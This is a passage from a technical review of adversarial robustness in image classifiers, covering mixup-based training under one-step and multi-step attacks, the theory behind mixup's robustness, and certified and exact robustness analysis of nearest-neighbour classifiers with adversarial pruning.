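*Puzzle Mix* (2020) compared several mixup methods against PGD attacks on CIFAR-100, using PreActResNet18. Its own method shifts the most informative regions of two images before combining them. The attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, half the usual 8/255, and a step size of 2/255. The Puzzle Mix network was the most robust, but the comparison was uneven because its training also included adversarial perturbations with a probability of 0.1.

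Even this small amount of adversarial training can have a clear effect. In a separate test on TinyImageNet, a Puzzle Mix network trained without it kept only 7.30% accuracy under FGSM, so mixing alone does not always give much protection even against a single-step attack. Adding adversarial training with a probability of 0.1 raised accuracy under attack to 13.91% and slightly lowered the error on unaltered images, from 37.58% to 37.16%. The lead under PGD may therefore come partly or entirely from the adversarial perturbations.

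*Mixup Inference* (2019) moved the mixing from training to the moment of classification. It mixes the image to be classified with other, unaltered images, $x_s$, drawn at random. If an attacker has added a perturbation $\delta$ to an image $x$, the network receives

$$\lambda(x+\delta)+(1-\lambda)x_s=\big[\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x_s\big]+\lambda\delta .$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to 4/255. The original image fades by the same proportion, so the method depends on the network's ability to classify mixed images, which it learns through mixup training. Because $x_s$ is chosen at random, the attacker also doesn't know the network's exact input.

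*Mixup Inference* tested the method on CIFAR-10 against an adaptive version of PGD, which sampled several images $x_s$ at each step and averaged the perturbations it found for them. Networks were still more accurate under this attack with the method than without it. This was a much better test than FGSM, but the following year Tramèr and colleagues circumvented Mixup Inference and twelve other defences.

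### Newer ways of mixing, still tested with one step

Input mixup and Manifold Mixup pair training images at random. In *k-Mixup Regularization for Deep Learning via Optimal Transport*, Greenewald, Gu and colleagues (2021) instead drew two random groups of $k$ images and matched each image in one group with an image in the other to minimise the total squared distance within pairs. They then mixed each pair in the usual way. With $k=1$, the method is ordinary input mixup.

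Suppose each image is a single number, and the two groups are (0, 10) and (9, 1). Pairing them in the order given gives a total squared distance of $9^2+9^2=162$. Swapping the partners reduces it to $1^2+1^2=2$, so k-mixup pairs 0 with 1 and 10 with 9. Because it mixes similar images, the mixtures stay closer to real data. If the data form separate clusters, the expected share of pairs that join different clusters shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$. For large $k$, the pairs that join two clusters mostly connect their facing sides, so their mixtures fall in the gap between the clusters.

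This is a sensible place to train a classifier that must resist small perturbations. Greenewald and colleagues report that k-mixup improved robustness on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, but they tested it only with FGSM. Given Manifold Mixup's results under PGD, the improvement may not hold against an attack with more steps.

They also applied their matching to hidden features and report that it improved Manifold Mixup's performance. In their experience, Manifold Mixup trained more slowly and needed more computation than input mixup, whereas Verma and colleagues describe its extra computation as negligible.

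Researchers still used FGSM as a test in 2026. *S²-FracMix* (2026) compared six methods of combining images, all with a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-100. The last column of the table shows accuracies calculated from the published error rates.

| Method | No attack | Random corruptions | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 79.45% | 46.66% | 11.76% |
| FMix | 78.91% | 50.58% | 11.65% |
| PuzzleMix | 79.96% | 51.04% | 19.48% |
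| AutoMix | 80.02% | 50.75% | 17.33% |
| AdAutoMix | 81.55% | 51.44% | 24.34% |
| S²-FracMix | 82.74% | 53.84% | 27.48% |

The newest method did best in every column, but a single gradient step fooled it on almost three images in four. At face value, these figures would also make it less robust than plain input mixup, which kept 40.70% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in Verma and colleagues' test. A difference in perturbation budget could easily produce this result, but neither table includes the budget.

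### Random damage and deliberate attacks

Mixing helps more reliably when nobody chooses the damage. Verma and colleagues trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-100 images and tested them on images that they had rotated, sheared or rescaled. A selection of the accuracies shows the pattern:

| Deformation | No mixup | Input mixup ($\alpha=1$) | Input mixup ($\alpha=2$) | Manifold Mixup ($\alpha=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
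| Rotation up to 20° | 52.96% | 55.55% | 56.48% | 60.08% |
| Rotation up to 80° | 24.19% | 26.72% | 25.34% | 29.95% |
| Shearing up to 28.6° | 55.92% | 58.16% | 60.01% | 62.85% |
| Zooming out, 140% | 19.34% | 41.81% | 42.02% | 45.29% |
| Zooming out, 180% | 7.98% | 18.11% | 18.02% | 15.68% |
| Zooming in, 60% | 12.68% | 13.75% | 13.12% | 11.49% |

Manifold Mixup had the best accuracy on 13 of the 17 deformations in the full set, including every rotation and shear, but it did worse than no mixup at three of the four zoom-in levels. The comparison included input mixup with $\alpha=2$, so stronger mixing alone can't explain the advantage on rotations and shears, and mixing at hidden layers evidently helped.

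Resistance to random changes is a much weaker property than resistance to an attacker. FGSM shifts the linear unit's output by 0.9 only because every pixel's change moves the output in the same direction. If each pixel instead changes by the same 0.03 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically shifts by only $0.03\times0.01\times\sqrt{3{,}000}\approx0.016$, about 1/55 as much.

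Real networks can also be more robust to random corruption without being more robust to adversarial attacks. In the tests reported in *S²-FracMix*, networks trained with FMix were almost four points more accurate than those trained with CutMix on randomly corrupted images, but no more accurate under the FGSM attack.

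## Why would interpolation stop a one-step attack but not a longer one?

Training on mixtures discourages steep slopes in the network's output around the training images, and a one-step attack relies on the slope at its starting point. A longer attack can move away from that point and find steep directions that the mixtures never covered. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known theory of why mixtures help against one-step attacks, but the theory does not cover what happens once an attack moves away from its starting point.

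### Mixing as a penalty on slopes

With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=0$, the network gives an image $x$ a score $f(x)$, which is positive when it favours class 1. It turns this score into the probability of class 1, $p=1/(1+e^{-f})$. The cross-entropy is then $\ell=\ln(1+e^{f})-yf$.

This loss is linear in the label, so a mixture labelled "70% class 1" has the same loss, on average, as the same mixture labelled class 1 in 70% of draws and class 0 in the rest. Input mixup can therefore be described without mixed labels. It moves a training image $x_i$ a fraction $a$ of the way towards another training image $r$ and keeps its original label. *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training* (Archambault, Mao and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar equivalence. The average of $a$ is 1/3 when $\alpha=1$ and 0.4 when $\alpha=2$.

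Zhang, Deng and colleagues expand the loss in powers of $a$ and stop at the second. With $v=r-x_i$, and with $f$, $p$ and their derivatives taken at $x_i$, the result is

$$\ell(x_i+av)\approx \ell(x_i)+a(p-y_i)\,\nabla f\cdot v+\frac{a^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,(\nabla f\cdot v)^2+\frac{a^2}{2}(p-y_i)\,v^\top\nabla^2 f\,v .$$

Averaging over $r$ and $a$ gives the ordinary loss plus three extra terms. The first depends on the slope of the score towards other training images, the second penalises the square of that slope, and the third depends on curvature. In networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the curvature term is zero almost everywhere.

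The first term can reward a steeper slope, instead of penalising it, when an image is misclassified. If the training images average to zero and the network has no biases (constants added at each layer), the term becomes $a(y_i-p)f(x_i)$, which is positive for a correctly classified image and negative for a misclassified one. *MixupE* (2022) found that the coefficient on the slope was negative for some CIFAR-10 images early in training.

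### From slopes to attacks

The same expansion gives an approximate adversarial loss. If the score is linear near $x$, the worst perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $\eta$ goes straight along the gradient, and the loss becomes

$$\ell(x)+\eta\,|p-y|\,\|\nabla f\|+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla f\|^2 .$$

These terms have the same form as the first two mixup terms. By matching them, Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove that the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate adversarial loss for attacks of size

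$$\eta_i=\mathbb{E}[a]\;\|x_i\|\;|\cos(\nabla f(x_i),x_i)| .$$

(The theorem replaces $\|x_i\|$ with a lower bound shared by all images, which makes $\eta_i$ slightly smaller.) A low mixup loss therefore implies a low adversarial loss at that size.

Under the theorem's assumptions, $\|x_i\|\,|\cos(\nabla f,x_i)|$ equals $|f(x_i)|/\|\nabla f(x_i)\|$, which is the distance from the image to the decision boundary if the slope stays constant. With $\alpha=1$, the theorem covers attacks up to size $\eta_i$, a third of that distance. An attack of that size could not change a correct label from a linear classifier anyway. The bound limits the loss within a fraction of the existing margin, but it doesn't show that the margin is large. To cover every $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which can have an $\ell_2$ size of 1.74, images would have to lie about 5.2 from the boundary, ten times the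 usual $\ell_2$ budget.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues recognise that the size depends on the trained weights, and they measured the cosine in a small network trained on 100 random points in ten dimensions. The smallest cosine among the points rose from 0.00002 to 0.06 during training, and several points had cosines above 0.8. These values may not carry over to images, because two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.32 in ten dimensions but only 0.018 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

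### Which assumptions fail?

- **Two classes, all training images correct.** Large networks often reach zero training error, so the second condition is realistic. The restriction to two classes is a simplification.
- **No biases, and images that average to zero.** Subtracting the mean image satisfies the second condition, but standard residual networks have biases, so the identity $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x$ fails.
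- **Small mixing steps.** With $\alpha=1$, an image moves a third of the way to another image on average, which is not small. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, who derived a similar expansion independently in *On Mixup Regularization* (2020), note that it is accurate only for small perturbations, though it often holds for larger ones if a linear layer follows. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found a close match, but on a two-dimensional toy dataset.
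- **A constant slope throughout the attack.** This fails for deep networks under larger attacks. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and the expansion ignores every piece except the one that contains the image.

The last assumption, that the slope is constant, matters most here. If it held, FGSM would find the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation in one step and PGD could not improve on it, but in practice PGD does. Since the two attacks are equally strong in the theory's simplified network, the theory can't explain why mixing stops one and not the other.

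Zhang, Deng and colleagues suggest that mixup helps against "small attacks, which tend to be single-step attacks". But a small attack can also take many steps, since single-step FGSM and multi-step PGD can have the same perturbation budget. Their attack experiment, on 1,000 SVHN images, used only FGSM, and they left multi-step attacks to future work. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) still gives their account as the explanation of mixup's robustness, and no theory from 2025 or 2026 appears to extend it to multi-step attacks.

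### Directions that mixing never tests

Even when its assumptions hold, the squared-slope penalty applies only to directions in which training images differ. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, it is also black in every mixture, so the penalty doesn't limit how strongly the score depends on that pixel, and an attacker can still change it.

Mixing at a hidden layer has the same problem, because it constrains the later layers only on the straight segments between the features of training examples. A change to the pixels can push the features off those segments in any direction that the earlier layers allow.

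An invented example makes the gap concrete. A layer has two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$. All images of class A have the features (1, 0) and the label 1, and all images of class B have (−1, 0) and the label −1. The later layers compute the score

$$s=h_1+c\,h_2 .$$

A mixture with weight $\lambda$ has the features $(2\lambda-1,\,0)$ and the label $2\lambda-1$. Its score is also $2\lambda-1$, so the classifier fits every mixture perfectly for any value of $c$. If $c=10$, a perturbation that moves $h_2$ by −0.2 changes the score of a class-A image from 1 to $1-10\times0.2=-1$, and the classifier confidently labels it B. If the earlier layers stretch pixel changes tenfold in this direction, the attacker needs an $\ell_2$ change of only 0.02 in the pixels.

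A lemma by Zhang, Deng and colleagues shows the same gap. For a network with one hidden layer, squared error and mixing at that layer, mixing adds a penalty proportional to $\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta$, where $\theta$ holds the output weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden features. In the example, only $h_1$ varies, so the penalty is proportional to $1^2$ and does not depend on $c$. A model in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026), which concerns learning across different environments rather than attacks, has a similar property. Mixing changes its loss only through the averages of the input squared and of the input times the label. Both averages are zero for a feature that is always zero, so only weight decay acts on that feature's weight.

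The lemma also shows how flattening can improve accuracy without improving robustness. Zhang, Deng and colleagues use the lemma to bound the gap between training and test error, and the bound shrinks when the features vary in fewer directions. But the penalty applies only to directions in which the features vary, so flattening also leaves more directions unpenalised. If each of ten classes collapses to a single point, almost every direction in a wide layer is unpenalised.

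*Noisy Feature Mixup* (Lim, Erichson and colleagues, 2021) extended the adversarial bound to mixing at hidden layers. The attack size in its bound includes the slope with respect to the features divided by the slope with respect to the pixels, so it shrinks when the earlier layers amplify pixel changes. Under the paper's assumptions, this size is again at most a fixed fraction of $|f|/\|\nabla f\|$, whichever layers the method mixes. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect more protection from mixing at hidden layers than from mixing at the input. It also requires the features at each mixing layer to average to zero, which is impossible directly after a ReLU unless every feature is zero.

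Their method addresses the missing directions by adding random noise to the mixed features. In the example, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each feature adds $0.01(1+c^2)$ to the average squared error. That is 1.01 for $c=10$ and 0.01 for $c=0$, so training now penalises a large $c$. Lim and colleagues report that adding noise made networks more robust to several kinds of perturbation than mixing alone did.

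### Would weight decay close the gap?

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each training step, would also reduce $c$. No mixture depends on $c$, so fitting the data would not offset this shrinkage, and $c$ would drift towards zero.

Real features are rarely this convenient. Suppose instead that $h_1$ carries no information about the class, and that $h_2$ is 0.1 for class A and −0.1 for class B. A perfect fit now requires $c=10$, and the same shift of −0.2 in $h_2$ still changes the output from 1 to −1. Weight decay can reduce $c$ only by making the fit worse. Even a small $c$ doesn't guarantee safety, because the earlier layers may turn a small pixel change into a large change in $h_2$, or into a change in $h_1$.

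Experiments with linear classifiers support both points. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin found that weakly regularised classifiers relied more on directions in which the data vary little, and had adversarial examples closer to the original images. The classifiers never relied on directions with no variation, so the first version of the example, with $h_2$ always zero, is an extreme case, and small but useful variation is the more realistic danger. Stronger regularisation reduced the problem, and Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that it might do so in deep networks too.

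### How extra steps find the gap

The example with $c=10$ shows that perfect mixing can leave a classifier fragile, but FGSM would break that classifier too, because the dangerous slope is already visible at (1, 0). A curved score can hide it:

$$s=h_1+25\,(1-h_1^2)\,h_2 .$$

This score also fits every mixture perfectly, because $h_2$ is zero on all of them. At (1, 0), the score's slope is 1 in the direction of $h_1$ and zero in the direction of $h_2$. Suppose an attacker can change each feature directly by up to 0.2. FGSM lowers $h_1$ to 0.8 and leaves $h_2$ unchanged, which gives a score of 0.8, so the label stays correct. PGD with steps of 0.05, started at (1, 0) for simplicity, proceeds as follows.

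| Step | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| 5 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −1.00 |

The first step reveals a slope along $h_2$, and the later steps follow it across the boundary. The second-order theory would not account for this. The slope at (1, 0) suggests that the boundary is a distance of 1 away, but PGD crosses it within 0.25. This is not gradient masking, because the gradients are accurate everywhere.

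Trained networks may not resemble this example. It shows only that a network can behave perfectly on every mixture and have high accuracy under FGSM, yet have zero accuracy under PGD.

### Does mixing smooth the classifier enough?

The opposing view is that real networks can't bend so freely, and that making them behave linearly between training points also smooths them elsewhere. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel-convoluted Deep Neural Networks with Data Augmentation*, started from this idea and added explicit smoothing. Their kernel-convoluted model replaces a network's output at $x$ with a weighted average of its outputs around $x$:

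$$f^K(x)=\int f(x-u)\,K(u)\,du .$$

The kernel $K$ is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) weighting, and its width $h$ sets how far the averaging reaches. In training, the method creates a mixed image, adds one or a few samples of Gaussian noise, averages the outputs and computes the loss. With three training images, mixup smooths the function along the sides of a triangle, while the combined method also smooths it around those sides.

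Kim and colleagues tested ResNet-34 networks against white-box FGSM and a 10-step version of it, with perturbation budgets of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.03 for CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Training | FGSM | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Input mixup | 75.63% | 51.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | Input mixup + kernel | 78.24% | 56.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | Input mixup | 38.79% | 22.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | Input mixup + kernel | 39.65% | 25.17% |

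On both datasets, smoothing helped more against the 10-step attack than against the one-step attack. This fits the missing-directions argument, since noise covers directions that mixtures leave out.

But the gain is small, at 4.25 points or less. One reason to expect this is that the best CIFAR-10 setting used a width of 0.01, about a third of the attack's budget, and random noise moves an output much less than an attack of the same size. The paper's theory bounds the error on unaltered images, not on attacked ones, and the bound gets looser as the kernel widens or the mixing gets stronger.

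The best evidence for the opposing view is the 51.82% accuracy that input mixup kept by itself. If that figure is right, a network trained without adversarial examples did slightly better than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 50.0% under a 7-step attack with almost the same nominal budget. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Verma and colleagues' finding that Manifold Mixup gave no significant protection against PGD.

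A weak attack is the more likely explanation. The main paper gives neither the step size nor the pixel scale, and if the budget applied to rescaled pixels, the actual perturbations could have been much smaller than 8/255. The attack results also omit the network trained without mixing, so we can't tell how much of the 51.82% came from mixup. Running AutoAttack on all three networks would show whether the attack was too weak and how much mixup contributed.

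## When does comparing an input with stored examples resist attack?

A nearest-neighbour classifier resists small perturbations when an input lies much closer to stored examples of its own class than to those of any other class. For 1-NN, which copies the label of the single closest example, a short calculation gives a perturbation size below which no attack can change the label.

### The safe radius

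Suppose that the nearest stored example of the right class is at distance $a$ from an input, and the nearest example of any other class is at a larger distance $b$. An attacker moves the input by a distance $r$. The input is now at most $a+r$ from the right-class example and at least $b-r$ from every example of another class. The label therefore cannot change as long as $a+r<b-r$, which means

$$r<\frac{b-a}{2}.$$

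With $a=1$ and $b=5$, the safe radius is 2. Gradient masking can't inflate this figure, because the calculation uses no gradients. The calculation works for any distance, provided the classifier and the attacker's budget both use that distance.

The guarantee is exact when the input lies on the straight line between the two examples. In other arrangements, the distance to the decision boundary is larger than guaranteed. For example, if both examples lie in the same direction from the input, at distances 1 and 5, the boundary is halfway between them, at distance 3.

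With two classes, the formula extends to odd $k$ if $a$ and $b$ are the distances from the input to the $q$-th nearest example of each class, where $q=(k+1)/2$ is the number of votes needed to win. A single mislabelled example next to the input removes the guarantee for $k=1$, but not necessarily for $k=3$.

### Why distances between features can mislead

If the classifier compares features instead of pixels, $a$ and $b$ are distances between features, but the attacker still changes pixels. A feature extractor with Lipschitz constant $L$ can stretch a pixel change of size $r$ into a feature change of up to $Lr$. The guarantee in pixel space is therefore

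$$r<\frac{b-a}{2L}.$$

With $L=10$, the safe radius of 2 shrinks to 0.2, less than the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The same reasoning applies to classifiers that output a score for each class. For these, *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives a safe radius equal to the gap between the top two scores divided by $\sqrt2\,L$.

Large distances between features alone are not evidence of safety. Multiplying every feature by 10 raises $a$ to 10 and $b$ to 50, but it also raises $L$ to 100, so the guarantee stays at 0.2. Stretching also compounds across layers. If each of ten layers can double a distance, $L$ can be as high as 1,024, and the guarantee falls to about 0.002.

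Even when the guarantee is tiny, there may be no attack, because $L$ describes the worst stretching anywhere, and the network may stretch much less around a given image. But Su and colleagues' attacks on tightly clustered features showed that the danger is real.

### How many neighbours?

Using more neighbours may make the vote harder to change, depending on whether the labels are certain. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) found this in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, which studied classification with two classes as the training set grows.

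In a region where 90% of inputs belong to class A and 10% to class B, mixed at random, the most accurate classifier labels everything A, and no small perturbation changes its answer. With plenty of data, 1-NN is right 82% of the time ($0.9^2+0.1^2$), but every stored B example creates a small patch that 1-NN labels B. As the training set grows, these patches become denser, and the perturbation needed to reach one from any input shrinks towards zero.

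Any fixed $k$ has the same problem, but only where the labels are uncertain. With $k=3$, the chance that three neighbours all belong to class B is only 1 in 1,000. But if there are 5,000 separate groups of three near the input, the chance that at least one is all B is more than 99%, and the attacker only has to find it. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that, for every fixed $k$, the distance to the nearest adversarial example in such regions converges to zero as the training set grows. More data can therefore make the classifier less robust even while its accuracy stays high.

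The remedy is to let $k$ grow with the training set. Robustness needs a much larger $k$ than ordinary accuracy does, because every group of neighbours that the attacker could reach must reflect the true mix of labels, not just a typical group. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that $k$ of the order of $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ is enough, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ the number of input values.

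That is too many neighbours to be useful. For MNIST, with $n=60{,}000$ and $d=784$, the expression comes to about 22,700 if the constant factor is 1. Each digit has only about 6,000 training images, so most of the neighbours would come from other classes. For CIFAR-10 it comes to about 40,800 of the 50,000 training images. To bring $k$ down to 1% of the training set, MNIST would need roughly 150 million images. A smaller $k$ may be enough, since the proof doesn't show that $k$ must grow this fast, and Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri leave the question open. Even with such a large $k$, kNN only becomes as robust as the most accurate possible classifier, which may not be robust itself.

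### Computing the exact distance to an error

Early attacks on kNN relied on guesses about where the nearest adversarial example might be. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, claimed that for 1-NN this example always lies on a straight line from the input to a stored example of another class. A counterexample has the input at (0, 0), the only right-class example at (0, 4) and the only wrong-class example at (5, 0). Moving towards (5, 0) changes the label after a distance of 0.90, but moving diagonally, towards the wrong-class example and away from the right-class one, changes it after 0.70. The safe-radius formula guarantees that the label stays the same within a distance of 0.50.

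Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, showed how to compute the exact distance. For an input $z$ and each stored example $x_j$ of a wrong class, they look for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that makes $x_j$ at least as close as every right-class example $x_i$:

$$\min_\delta \tfrac12\|\delta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z+\delta-x_j\|^2\le\|z+\delta-x_i\|^2\ \text{ for all } i.$$

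The squared terms in $\delta$ cancel, so each constraint is linear. The problem is therefore a convex quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently. The smallest solution over all $x_j$ is the exact answer. For neural networks with ReLU units, the equivalent problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

Each program also has a dual, a companion problem whose solutions give lower bounds. One quick bound uses the distance from $z$ to the plane halfway between $x_i$ and $x_j$. For each wrong-class example, it takes the largest such distance over the right-class examples, since the attacker must cross all of those planes. The bound is the smallest of these values, and it is never lower than $(b-a)/2$.

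Each MNIST input has about 54,000 wrong-class examples, but the bounds rule out nearly all of them, leaving an average of 2.53 programs to solve. The table shows average $\ell_2$ distances for 100 correctly classified test images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Quick lower bound | 1.370 | 1.073 |
| Exact distance | 1.491 | 1.128 |
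| Attack on a smooth substitute | 1.616 | 1.264 |
| Straight-line attack, best of 10 | 1.755 | 1.413 |
| Straight-line attack, one try | 1.851 | 1.446 |

On MNIST, a single straight-line attack overstated the true distance by 24%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also compared 1-NN with a small convolutional network under attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. On MNIST, 1-NN fell from 96.59% accuracy to 72.94%, while the network fell from 98.93% to 18.32%. On Fashion-MNIST, 1-NN fell from 76.53% to 21.75%, and the network from 90.64% to 18.15%. The accuracies under attack are exact for 1-NN but upper bounds for the network. Wang, Liu and colleagues mention no adversarial training for the network, so it is a weak baseline. They don't claim that 1-NN is the better model, and they note that it classifies even unaltered images badly on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

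For larger $k$, the attacker can succeed with many different combinations of neighbours, and exact computation soon becomes impractical. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore computed bounds for telling 0s from 8s. The average distance was between 2.268 and 2.494 at $k=1$, and between 2.183 and 3.786 at $k=9$. The upper bound at $k=9$ is 73% above the lower one, although they call the bounds tight, so we can't tell from these figures whether extra neighbours made the classifier more robust.

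A more direct search for larger $k$ uses Voronoi cells. For 1-NN, a Voronoi cell is the region of inputs that share the same nearest example. A higher-order cell is the region that shares the same $k$ nearest examples, so every input inside it gets the same label. *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) proposes starting from the input's own cell and searching outwards, cell by cell, until one has a different label. This avoids checking distant cells, but the number of cells still grows very quickly with $k$, exponentially according to *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020).

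Researchers kept working on guarantees for kNN. *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* (2026) cites verification methods from 2022 and 2024. No tests from 2025 or 2026 appear to have replaced the measurements above.

### Removing examples that conflict

The safe radius is small when stored examples of different classes lie close together. One remedy is to delete some of them. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proposed a pruned 1-NN rule for two classes:

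1. For each stored example, look at the labels of its nearby examples. If a large enough majority agrees, record that label as the confident one. In their experiments, the majority had to exceed 95%.
2. Mark the example for keeping if its own label matches its confident label and all examples within a distance $r$ have the same confident label.
3. Find the largest set that contains every marked example and has no two examples of different classes within $r$ of each other.
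4. Classify new inputs by their nearest neighbour in this set.

The number of neighbours consulted in step 1 grows only with the logarithm of $n$ and is about 157 for 2,000 training examples. The trade-off is that the guarantee covers only regions where data are dense and one label clearly dominates.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tested the rule on Halfmoon (synthetic two-dimensional data), Abalone (seven measurements of shellfish) and MNIST 1s and 7s. Under white-box attack, it did better than plain 1-NN on Halfmoon and Abalone at every perturbation budget. On MNIST, where 2,000 examples are few for 784 dimensions, it did slightly worse at small budgets and better at large ones. But the tests used a straight-line attack and FGSM on a smooth substitute, neither of which finds the nearest adversarial example.

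Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, simplified the rule and tested it with an exact attack. Their method, adversarial pruning, skips the confident labels and keeps the largest set in which examples of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. If an input is at distance $t$ from a kept example of its own class, every kept example of another class is at least $2r-t$ away, so by the safe-radius formula the input is safe from perturbations of size up to $r-t$. For two classes, standard graph algorithms find the largest set efficiently. For three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but an approximate solution still keeps examples of different classes at least $2r$ apart.

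The two methods also aim at different ideal classifiers. Suppose a thin strip of class B runs through a large region of class A. The most accurate classifier labels the strip B, which leaves the A inputs beside it open to attack. A classifier that must be right everywhere within a radius $r$ of each input may do better by labelling the strip A. Yang and colleagues call the best such classifier $r$-optimal, and adversarial pruning approximates it. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) later proved that, under suitable conditions, nearest-neighbour classifiers trained on the pruned data converge to the $r$-optimal classifier as the training set grows.

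Yang and colleagues used nine two-class datasets and set $r=0.3$. The table shows some of their 1-NN results. The second column is the average $\ell_\infty$ distance to the nearest adversarial example without a defence, and the columns after it show how many times larger that distance became with each defence. Adversarial training here means adding correctly labelled adversarial examples to the stored set.

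| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's rule | Adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 0.070 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 3 or 5 | 0.075 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0 or 6 | 0.029 | 0.90 | 1.93 | 2.59 |
| Halfmoon | 0.058 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.78 |
| Diabetes | 0.035 | 0.83 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

Adversarial pruning increased the distance on all nine datasets. It matched the older rule on four and beat it on five. Adversarial training reduced the distance on eight of the nine, probably because an altered example from class A, stored near class B, leaves less room around the class B inputs.

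The exact attack also shows that the older tests overstated robustness. For undefended 1-NN on MNIST 1s and 7s, the straight-line attack gave an average distance of 0.161 and the smooth substitute gave 0.262, but the true average was 0.070.

The gains on images are small and don't carry over directly to pixels. Yang and colleagues first reduced each image to 25 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and the attacker changed those numbers. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.01 can shift one of the numbers by up to 0.28, before rescaling, so the Lipschitz problem arises even with a linear feature extractor. The averages include only correctly classified inputs, so they don't measure how much the pruning reduced accuracy.

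### The geometric case for nearest neighbours

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) that 1-NN is robust to perturbations that push an image off the data manifold, the thin sheet on which natural images lie. Each stored example has a Voronoi cell, the region closer to it than to any other stored example. When the examples cover the manifold densely, these cells are narrow along it but extend far out from it, so an input pushed off the manifold tends to stay in a cell of the right class.

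Their guarantee resembles the safe radius. Let $2R$ be the smallest gap between the sheets of different classes. An input pushed a distance $\epsilon$ off its own sheet is still at least $2R-\epsilon$ from the sheet of any other class. If every point on a sheet is within $\delta$ of a stored example of its class, the input is at most $\epsilon+\delta$ from a stored example of its own class. The classifier is therefore right whenever $\delta\le 2(R-\epsilon)$.

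For comparison, they model adversarial training as a method that is certain to be right only within $R$ of each training example. On two parallel flat sheets with a gap of 2, 1-NN needs a stored example within 1.41 of every point to resist perturbations of 0.5, while this model needs one within 0.87. If the sheets have 20 dimensions, the model needs about 18,000 times as many examples as 1-NN. Real networks can generalise beyond $R$ from their training examples, so this result is weak evidence of how much data adversarial training needs in practice.

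Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's MNIST experiment makes 1-NN look more robust than it is. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, 1-NN kept 78% accuracy on adversarial examples that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%, but those examples were made to fool the network. At this budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which a classifier can give only one label, so no classifier's true robust accuracy can exceed about 11%, the share of the most common digit. When they aimed an attack at 1-NN instead, it fooled 1-NN but not the network. Many of the altered digits had begun to look like the wrong class to a person as well, so some of these errors are arguably reasonable.

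At smaller budgets, adversarial training does better than 1-NN on MNIST. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite 88.79% accuracy for the network of Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 0.3, under the best white-box attack of the time. Wang, Liu and colleagues found by exact calculation that 1-NN was 72.94% accurate at a budget of only 0.1.

The main obstacle is the number of stored examples. To put one within $\delta$ of every point on a flat sheet with $m$ dimensions and sides of length $w$, a regular grid needs about

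$$\left(\frac{\sqrt m\,w}{2\delta}\right)^m$$

examples. With $w=20$ and $\delta=1$, this is 200 for two dimensions and $10^{15}$ for ten. The number of pixels doesn't matter, only the number of ways in which the data can vary. Halving $\delta$ multiplies the requirement by $2^m$, or 1,024 in ten dimensions.

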